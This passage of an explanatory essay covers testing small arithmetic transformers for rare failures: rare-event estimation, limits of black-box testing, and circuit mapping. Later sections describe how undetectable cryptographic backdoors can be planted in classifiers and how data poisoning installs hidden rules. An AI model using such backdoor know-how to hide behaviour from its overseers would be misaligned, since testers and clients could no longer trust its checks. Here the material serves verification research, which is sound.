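The first method treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. It does this over 256 batches of 256 inputs, updating the probabilities after each batch. The method works poorly when the output depends on combinations of tokens, as in the minus-sign fault, where no single digit makes two numbers identical.

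The second method takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input with a frequency proportional to p(x) × exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the target token's score and T sets how strongly the walk favours high scores.

Both methods need to find inputs that produce the token, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A failure tied to a hidden trigger could be just as hard to find.

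### Estimating from internal values

Wu and Hilton's other approach runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the vector of internal values from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines the first part of every vector with the second part of every other, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these for which the target token has the highest score.

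This recombination would be valid if the two parts were independent, but being uncorrelated is a weaker condition. With far more than 65,536 runs, the method improved for a while and then plateaued, still performing worse than the search methods. Wu and Hilton attribute the plateau to the independence assumption.

The loss for each estimate was r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the position-by-position search and 2.16 for recombination. Using the best single constant as the estimate for every token would have given 2.62. A search method also did best on the smaller models, although on the one-layer model it was the position-by-position search.

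The search methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Before computing these results, Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Testers who need such a method don't know those probabilities, so they can't make the same adjustment.

### Splitting one rare event into likelier ones

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the estimates without that adjustment and added a new method adapted from multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If 40% of the cases that reach each of 22 successive thresholds pass it, and 57% of those that pass all 22 also pass a final one, the probability of passing them all is 0.4²² × 0.57, or about 10⁻⁹.

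The method works on the model's internal values just before the final scores:

1. It runs the model on 65,536 random inputs, records a vector of 512 values for each, and rescales the vectors so that the values are uncorrelated and equally spread.
2. It assumes a probability distribution for the rescaled vectors. Each value independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more likely.
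3. It gives each vector a margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero.
4. It starts with 2,000 of the recorded vectors and sets a threshold that 40% of them reach.
5. It discards the vectors below the threshold and copies the others at random until there are 2,000 again.
6. It moves each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the assumed distribution, rejecting any step that would take the margin below the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region above the threshold.
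7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, and then multiplies together the shares that passed.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same three models and eight distributions. They scored the results in several ways, two of which show the main disagreement. The first penalises an overestimate and an underestimate equally if they are off by the same factor. The second is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's loss but gives a zero estimate a large finite penalty. For an estimate 1,000 times too high or too low, the penalty is about 59 under the first rule. Under the second, it is about 6 if the estimate is too high and 992 if it is too low.

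| Method | Equal penalties: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Heavier penalty for underestimates: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| Recombination | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Position-by-position search | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though its lead on the two-layer model is too small to matter. Recombination does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Splitting's estimates are closer on average but occasionally far too low. A developer deciding whether a dangerous system is safe to release would probably prefer recombination, while one with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer splitting.

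The search methods did best in 2024 but now do worst. Much of the reversal comes from scoring their estimates of zero without adjustment, although Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made recombination perform worse.

None of the four is accurate. Under equal penalties, a loss of 17 corresponds to an estimate wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 to one wrong by a factor of about 1,300. A few very bad estimates raise these averages, so the estimates for most tokens are better than this, but a tester wouldn't know which ones were bad.

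The benchmark is uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under equal penalties. Splitting's advantage is largest for the rarest tokens, while recombination did better on the two-layer and four-layer models for tokens that had appeared at least 2,000 times.

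Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination to produce one estimate. By my calculation from the published operation counts, that estimate needs about 1/500 as much arithmetic as running the two-layer model 4.3 billion times. But those runs give the probabilities of all tokens at once, so splitting saves only about half the arithmetic for 256 tokens.

The distribution assumed in step 2 can greatly change the estimate. Parulekar and Liu tried several on 12 tokens with random hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with their usual Student-t distribution, and to zero with one that made extreme values even more likely. The recorded vectors are of little help in choosing a distribution, because the target event lies far beyond almost all of them. Some of the vectors that splitting reaches may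 not correspond to any possible input.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

With random decoding, a model can also fail in a small fraction of its responses to the same prompt. Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the probability of failure when BEAVER's guaranteed bounds on it are too wide to be useful.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They sample replies from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested over 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In their simplest group of events, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy.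 On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The copy has the same weakness as the altered subtraction test. If training makes some routes to the event much more likely but not others, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the weights they observe whether the copy has missed a route.

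*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to unfinished replies. At set points, the method copies replies that seem likely to lead to the event and drops some of the others, then adjusts how much each remaining reply counts in the estimate to compensate. All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is right on average no matter how badly the method chooses which replies to copy.

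A poor choice still makes individual estimates less reliable. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. One of the best versions of the method averaged within 1% of that figure over 40 runs, though this was partly luck, since the figure itself came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. Single runs were typically off by more than the probability itself. This version was about twice as efficient as random sampling, while one that chose beginnings only by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient as random sampling.

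The gains can be larger at less extreme probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models comply with harmful requests. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples drawn by importance sampling agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Forecasting from the worst test questions

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has tested a model on 1,000 queries, expects 100,000 in use, and wants to know how bad the worst of those 100,000 will be.

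For each test query, the method measures the probability that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single reply, because a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts is riskier than one that fails once in a billion, even if both pass a single-reply test. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, a single run of the model gives its probability, as it does for the digits of a sum.

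The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score −ln(−ln P), where P is a query's failure probability. The share of queries above a given score then falls exponentially as the score rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected highest score by the same amount. This is equivalent to shrinking −ln P by a constant factor.

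Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a P of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have a P of at least 10⁻⁴. The threshold value of −ln P falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold reduction in the fraction of queries multiplies it by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln P for the worst query | Failure probability P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
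| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and gave an underestimate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecast.

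The gap between the two methods was wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a set failure probability when too few had exceeded it in the test to measure the share directly. The extreme-value method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the simpler one by about 3.7. A bell curve fitted mostly to ordinary queries can be slightly wrong about the worst ones and still misestimate how common they are by a factor of thousands.

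Forecasting has a practical advantage for AI agents that act on real systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the extreme-value forecast because importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

The forecast assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Even when the distributions are identical, the forecast works only if the ten riskiest test queries help predict the failure rate on still riskier ones. They would not help predict the minus-sign fault, because ten ordinary subtractions might show how often the model gets a difficult borrow wrong, but not what it does when the numbers are identical.

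### Why an estimate is not a limit

An importance-sampling test that finds no failures can't guarantee a lower limit on the failure rate than a random test of the same size that finds none. After n draws without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that failing inputs have a total probability of at most 3.0/n in the distribution used for importance sampling. But probabilities add up to 1, so making some inputs more likely makes others less likely. If the failures are among the inputs that became less likely, their total probability in the original distribution could be higher than 3.0/n.

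To estimate rates below that limit, a tester has to assume something about where the failures are or how the probabilities behave beyond the data. Most of the evidence for such assumptions comes from cases where researchers could measure the true rate by brute force. The methods based on internal values were checked this way on models with at most four layers and inputs of independently drawn tokens. Jones and colleagues used much larger models, but their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

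The failing inputs that a search finds are more useful for verification than its estimate of the failure rate. A confirmed error refutes a claim of correctness, regardless of the assumptions used to find it. If the search finds no failing inputs, its estimate is zero, the same as for a perfect model.

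## What the absence of known failures is worth

An untested model has no known failures, so it meets the third condition of the known-good standard. For that condition, Quirke and colleagues require only "no known failure modes" and set no minimum for how thoroughly anyone must look. Their rule of thumb, a million questions without an error, belongs to the second condition, which concerns edge cases. A claim of no known failures therefore depends at least as much on how thoroughly people have looked for failures as on the model.

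### What to report about the search

Nobody has proved that the encryption methods in everyday use are secure, so people trust a method largely because others have tried hard to break it and failed. But a method that has survived such attempts can still be broken suddenly. SIKE, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, initially passed the tests of the US standards institute NIST. In 2022 researchers found an attack that took an hour on a standard PC, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

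HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review by July 2026. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The length of a search is evidently a poor guide to its quality, because the right method can quickly find a flaw that other methods have missed for years.

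In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. The same information would be useful for a language model, along with who searched for failures and what access they had. The people who trained a model are likely to test for the failures they already had in mind, and outsiders may think of others. Quirke and colleagues published their models' weights, so anyone can continue the search. Access matters because searchers can use the weights to identify inputs that random questions would almost never include.

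The report should also state what the testers graded. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) had language models write out every step of 700 additions of 5- to 35-digit numbers. One model got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. It wrote the correct digit in 14.2% of steps. A test that graded only final sums would not count any of these errors as failures.

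The most useful evidence would come from testing the search itself. One person plants failures in copies of the model, and another, who doesn't know what they are, looks for them. If the search finds ten out of ten, we can say with 95% confidence that it has at least a 74% chance of finding a failure of that kind (0.05^(1/10) = 0.74). The 74% applies to real failures only if they are at least as easy to find as the planted ones. If the search misses all ten, finding no failures in the real model is very weak evidence that it has none.

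A search that finds nothing is also stronger evidence when the searchers have succeeded on a closely related target. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. It found no better attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that encryption based on unstructured lattices is secure.

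Explanations of models can also turn out to have failures that nobody knew about. For example, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each supposed to describe how a language model performs one task. They searched for the inputs on which each circuit's output differed most from the full model's, and found that two of the three circuits failed to match the model.

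### Why queries alone can't settle the matter

Suppose two models give the same answers except on a set of inputs with total probability ε, where one model is right and the other is wrong. If a tester draws m inputs independently, the probability that none of them falls in this set is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When none does, the tester sees identical answers from both models and must reach the same verdict on both.

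To find out how many queries make this unlikely, we can use the fact that 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε). The chance of missing the set is at most η if

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mε) ≤ η, which holds when m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

Using the same arithmetic as a confidence bound, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, for ε = 0.001, 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of hitting the set and 4,606 give a 99% chance. Srivastava presents these as the numbers required, but the argument shows only that they are enough, and slightly fewer will do.

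The formula shows how long random testing would take to expose failures like those in earlier examples. The last column is for a tester who suspects the right class of inputs and draws questions only from it.

| Failing inputs | Share of random inputs | Random queries for a 95% chance of a hit | Queries within the suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 42 lists that the counting model got wrong | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 | 15 |
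| Full-length cascades in five-digit addition | 1 in 22,000 | 67,000 | 1 |
| A six-digit number minus itself | 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 1 |
| A ten-digit number minus itself | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 1 |

The counting model had no known failures until Lee and colleagues tested it on every list, but 15 queries in the right class would probably have exposed the fault.

### Lower limits on a tester's error

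A clean record is most misleading when failing inputs are rarer in the test than in use. Suppose one model adds five-digit numbers perfectly and another fails on every full-length cascade but on no other sums. These cascades make up 0.0045% of random sums but 90% of the sums in the earlier example of an accountant checking a budget, so the second model would get 90% of the accountant's sums wrong.

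With 10,000 random queries, there is a 64% chance that none is a full-length cascade. When that happens, the tester gives the same estimate for both models, and the errors of the two estimates add up to at least 90 percentage points, for an average of at least 45. Across all cases, the average error is at least 29 points.

Let δ be the probability of the failing set in use, and let L be the difference between the model's failure rate inside the set and outside it. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ on the tester's average error for at least one of the two models. Srivastava proves a limit half as large for a passive tester, who draws questions at random from the test distribution:

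average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava scatters the failing inputs over the domain at random. Every new question then has probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and m questions have at most an mε chance of hitting any. The failing inputs also make up about ε of the inputs in use, because they are scattered evenly, so the limit contains ε instead of δ:

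average error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

The table gives both limits in percentage points, with ε = 0.0045%, δ = 90% and L = 1.

| Queries | Chance that random queries miss the failing set | Limit for a passive tester | Limit for an adaptive tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.6% | 21.5 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 63.8% | 14.3 | 0.0006 |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 0.25 | None |

The adaptive limit is tiny because it concerns failures that are as rare in use as in the test. Srivastava also leaves out a condition the proof needs, that the inputs in use must be spread over far more than m possibilities. If users submit only ten different sums, a tester can try all ten and learn the failure rate exactly, but the formula still gives a limit above zero.

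### How far the limits apply to trained models

These limits apply to models that Srivastava constructs to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava acknowledges that the limits don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

The adaptive limit depends on failures that follow no pattern, but many known failures of small trained models follow one. A tester who understands carrying would try 55555+44445 early on, and that single query would expose the second addition model's failure. Other failures may be harder to predict. Those that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found often differed from one trained transformer to the next. Only experiments like theirs can show how common such failures are.

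We can still learn a lot from a clean random test despite the passive limit. If the inputs in use come from the test distribution, δ equals ε, and even the stronger version of the limit never exceeds about 0.2/m. For a million queries, that is 0.2 failures per million. The errors in the table are large because the accountant's sums differ so much from the test questions.

### What access to the internals would add

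Srivastava's remedy is a probe, a program that reads a model's internal values and flags the inputs on which the model has switched to its failing behaviour. Suppose the probe flags a share α₁ of those inputs and correctly passes a share α₀ of the others. The tester can then estimate how common the failing inputs are from the share flagged, using the same algebra that corrects for an unreliable grader. The estimate's precision depends on the probe's quality, γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, and no longer on how rare the failing inputs are in the test.

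Srivastava concludes that 18 × ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) test inputs and the same number of inputs from use are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within r, with confidence 1 − η. With γ = 0.9, a margin of one percentage point (r = 0.01) and 95% confidence (η = 0.05), that is about 1.2 million of each.

The proof contains an error that matters when failing inputs are rare. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. Srivastava's formulas then give a failure rate of −0.8% instead of 1%, even with unlimited data.

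The comparison with black-box testing is also unfair, because the probe method uses inputs from actual use. A tester who has those inputs can grade the model's answers to them, and about 18,000 graded answers would give the same precision. To measure how often the probe misses failing inputs, the tester would also need some failing inputs, and a model with a clean record has no known ones. Examining the model's internals is more likely to help by showing the tester where to look for failures.

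### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Failures can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for a client can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can then slightly alter any input to change the classifier's output. Without the key, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

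If secure digital signatures exist, a tester who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This result applies to any classifier. For testers who have the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple kinds of model, neither a transformer. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network.

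Inputs that activate such a backdoor almost never occur by chance, so it doesn't make a confidence bound false, but it matters when someone with the key chooses the inputs. It can also stay hidden only in a domain too large to search. In five-digit addition, a tester can run all 10 billion sums and find every wrong answer, including any that someone planted.

### How the assumptions stand in 2026

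Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Proving any one of them would also prove that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question. People therefore believe in undetectable backdoors on the same kind of evidence as they trust a model with no known failures.

The signature assumption needs only one secure scheme, so it can hold even without HAWK. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes, are unaffected. Outsiders can't yet check that statement, though by that date there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

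Anthropic's quantum attack on lattices doesn't apply to the assumption that Goldwasser and colleagues use, which concerns general lattices without the extra structure. Even against structured lattices, the attack is theoretical. It gains its advantage only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two main standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

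A more sweeping claim failed in August. Daniel Simon had proposed an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed that it can't work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Bernstein (2026) points to their computer-checked proof that the computation the algorithm needs, allowing for failed attempts, grows at least as fast as 2^(n/9) for problems of size n.

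*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that brute force can find a planted clique whose size is around the logarithm of the number of nodes in the network, while every fast method known in June 2025 needed a clique around the square root of that number. In a network of a million nodes, brute force needs a clique of a few dozen nodes, while those fast methods need one of about 1,000.

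If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, testers might benefit. For example, an efficient algorithm for general lattice problems could expose the backdoors that depend on those problems being hard.

### Living with a backdoor nobody can find

Clients may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the company prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the client supplied or could check. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help if the client also relies on the company to design the procedure. Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor, since the kind based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret alteration if the client knows roughly how large the alteration is. Noise can't be used for addition, because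 changing a digit changes the correct answer.

Developers who train their own models face a narrower threat if an attacker can influence only the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples (the responses the model learns to give). An attacker can install a secret rule this way only if training can learn it from those labels, in which case a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

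Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, or who tailor the poisoned texts themselves to the secret.

It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after something has gone wrong. Until one of those produces an example, the model has no known failures.

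## Showing how the model does the task

The first condition of the known-good standard is that people understand the mechanism. It is the hardest condition to meet and the only one that could rule out failures on untested inputs. To meet it, researchers need an algorithm and a proof that it gives the right answer on every input. They also need to match each step of the algorithm to particular components of the model, and to run experiments on those components that could show the match to be wrong.

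Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set similar conditions for a valid explanation of a neural network. It must refer to real parts of the network, trace a chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. They don't require it to cover every input, because most researchers in the field want to understand a model rather than certify it. An explanation used to verify a model must also cover every input.

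### The addition algorithm

Quirke and colleagues describe an algorithm with three operations. The first, TriCase, classifies each column as "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain". These are the start, stop and pass labels from the list of edge cases, so a column is uncertain when its digits sum to 9.

The second, TriAdd, settles the uncertain columns. It takes the class of a column and the settled result for the column to its right. It returns "carry" if the column's class is "carry", or if the column is uncertain and the result to its right is "carry". Otherwise it returns "no carry". An uncertain units column counts as "no carry", because nothing carries into it.

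The third operation adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the total. Adding the settled carry from the right, and again keeping only the last digit, gives the digit of the answer. The sum 28547+31453 uses all three classes:

| Column | Digits | Class | Settled | Last digit of the sum | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7 + 3 | Carry | Carry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
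| 1 | 4 + 5 | Uncertain | Carry | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 | Uncertain | Carry | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 + 1 | Uncertain | Carry | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 + 3 | No carry | No carry | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Column 4 sends no carry, so the leading digit is 0 and the answer is 060000.

The algorithm is easy to prove correct. TriAdd applies the carry rule of school addition, so its result for a column is correct whenever its result for the column to the right is correct. The units column receives no carry, so its result is correct, and so is the result for every column to its left, however long the numbers are.

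The model has to finish most of this before it writes anything, and it starts while it is still reading the second number. In the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues describe in most detail, the class of column 2 appears when the model reads that column's second digit, and the class of column 1 appears one token later. When the model reads the units digit, it determines the carry out of column 1. At the equals sign, it determines the carries out of columns 2, 3 and 4 and produces the leading digit. It then works out the last digit of each column's sum just before it writes the corresponding digit of the answer.

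### Finding the algorithm in the weights

To build this map, Quirke and colleagues divided the model into nodes. A node is an attention head or an MLP at one token position. An MLP is a part of the network that processes each token position separately. The researchers considered three explanations of how the nodes produce the leading digit.

The first hypothesis was that the model keeps the operations of the older single-layer model and checks five alternatives: column 4 carries by itself, or column 4 sums to 9 and column 3 carries, and so on down to the units. The researchers dropped it because the model seemed to have too few useful nodes in the right places for so many checks. The second hypothesis was that the model stores the full sum of each column, a number from 0 to 18. The third was that it uses the three-class algorithm. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in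 which a set of values varies most, supported the third hypothesis by showing that the outputs of several attention heads fell into three groups, matching the three classes.

Ablation then showed which answer digits depend on which node. When the researchers replaced the output of one head at the units digit with its average, accuracy fell on the four leading digits of the answer but not on the last two. Ablating a node that determines the carry out of column 1 should have this effect, because the last two digits don't depend on that carry.

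This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quirke and colleagues adjusted their description of the algorithm to fit their experimental results, so it was bound to agree with many of them. Results that the description didn't predict are more informative, and activation patching produced one. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry out of column 1, which it has already worked out at the units digit. The simplest design would reuse that value, but patching showed that the model works out the class of column 1 again. Quirke and colleagues think this is left over from training, in which the model first learned the simple classes and later learned to handle cascades.

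They describe the resulting rule as using the earlier value only when the two values differ. Taken literally, that rule always gives the earlier value, because when the two values agree, it doesn't matter which one the model uses. The experiment would make more sense if the model used the earlier value only when column 1 is uncertain.

The 2026 version of the paper adds experiments. In one, the researchers gradually changed the carry signal entering the component that combines it with the digit sum. The output switched abruptly from one digit to the next, as expected if that component treats the carry as a yes-or-no value. In another, they patched single connections into this component and found that these connections transmit the carry, but that it also arrives by other routes.

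### Searching other models for the same steps

The steps found in one model might be an accident of its training, so Quirke and colleagues described each step in a form that a program could search for in other models. Each description specifies which input digits a node should attend to, which answer digits it should affect, what kind of question it should matter for, and what patterns its outputs should form. The program also checks the order of the steps, since the model must classify every column before it writes the first digit of the answer.

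In 2025, the program found all the required steps in all fifteen two-layer addition models, which handled from 5 to 15 digits. The 2026 version covers 46 models, including 27 accurate ones that can add. Quirke and Barez had earlier retrained their single-layer model with a different random seed, optimizer and answer format, and found essentially the same algorithm, with the same weakness on cascades.

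Some of these requirements would hold for any accurate model, whatever its algorithm. For example, no model can reliably get the leading digit of 55555+44445 right without first using every column. The three groups of outputs are better evidence, because a model that stored full column sums wouldn't need to produce them.

The search also can't show that a model is correct, even when it finds the algorithm in the weights. The 14-digit addition model fails 199 times in a million, although the algorithm never fails. Evidently, a model can contain every step of the algorithm and still carry out some of them imprecisely.

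A developer who retrains a model has to locate the steps of its calculation again, because a map of which nodes perform each step in one model does not carry over to the next. Quirke and colleagues reported in 2024 that minor changes in training often moved a calculation to different nodes, and they had to adjust their tests by hand.

### Keeping only the mapped parts

Ablating one node at a time shows that the node matters, but not that the map is complete. To test completeness, the 2026 version keeps only the nodes on the map and disables everything else. A five-digit addition model has 152 nodes, eight at each of 19 token positions (one more position than before, because this model writes a plus sign in front of its answer). Its accuracy was 0.94 with only the 48 mapped nodes and 0.00 with random sets of 48 nodes.

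Almost any roughly correct map would do far better than a random set of nodes, so this comparison is an easy test. If addition needs even 20 particular nodes, a random set of 48 from the 152 has less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of including them all. Swapping a few mapped nodes for unmapped ones would be a harder test.

An accuracy of 0.94 means that the mapped nodes by themselves fail about 60,000 times in a million, while accurate addition models fail fewer than ten times. The 0.94 also depends on replacing the outputs of the other 104 nodes with average values. Accuracy fell to 0.62 when the replacements were values from unrelated questions, which disturb the rest of the network more. The map clearly includes most of what matters for addition, but the parts it omits affect thousands of times more answers than the model gets wrong.

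The same test exposed a larger gap in the map of models that both add and subtract. These models use many of the same attention heads to work out digits for both operations, and a shared component in the last layer combines the digits with the carries or borrows. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes of a six-digit and an eight-digit model, addition stayed accurate but subtraction accuracy fell. The map had left out several heads in the last layer that supply borrows. Restoring about ten nodes recovered the lost accuracy.

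Ablating one node at a time misses redundant heads. If two heads deliver the same borrow, disabling either one leaves the answer correct because the other still delivers it. Both heads therefore look useless, and the map leaves them out.

Researchers had seen this problem in a larger model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. A smaller, simpler circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the full circuit did. The researchers then tested both circuits for completeness. A circuit is complete if removing the same nodes from it and from the whole model has the same effect on both. The simple circuit did worse when they removed random sets of nodes, but both did about equally badly when they searched for the sets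 that caused the largest disagreement between circuit and model.

Nobody can run the completeness test in full, even on a small model. A circuit of 48 nodes has 2⁴⁸ subsets, or about 281 trillion, and each needs its own set of test questions. The full test would replace testing every input with testing every subset, so in practice researchers sample the subsets or search among them.

Studies of larger models often use a looser standard. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) ranks the connections in a model by importance, and one of its definitions of a circuit is the smallest set with a faithfulness score above 0.85. That threshold is reasonable for the study's purpose, which is to compare the parts that different tasks use, but it would be far too low for a claim about failures in a million questions.

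### From a verified model to a hypothesis

In 2024, Quirke and colleagues presented their five-digit addition model as fully verified and known-good. In 2025, they claimed to have explained its algorithm in detail. In the 2026 version, they offer the explanation as a hypothesis for others to challenge. The algorithm hardly changed over these two years, and the evidence for it grew. The claim became more modest mainly because the new tests could measure what the explanation leaves out.

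*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), a study of a different task, had already argued that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Finding a circuit is only a first step, because the evidence for what the circuit does is often a correlation observed on one set of inputs.

The change exposes a weakness in the standard, which requires people to understand the mechanism but doesn't specify any result that would show they don't. In 2024, a model became known-good once its researchers decided they had documented enough. A stricter version could require the mapped parts to pass the same tests as the whole model, including the test for each class of edge case. No published map of an addition model has been shown to meet that requirement.

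The models that subtract also do things that no textbook algorithm would include. For example, some start to estimate the sign of the answer after reading only the first digit of the question. If that digit is 8 or 9, the answer is more likely to be positive. This guess is sometimes wrong, and Quirke and colleagues note that it works against high accuracy. An account that listed only the correct steps would omit this possible source of error.

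### When several explanations fit

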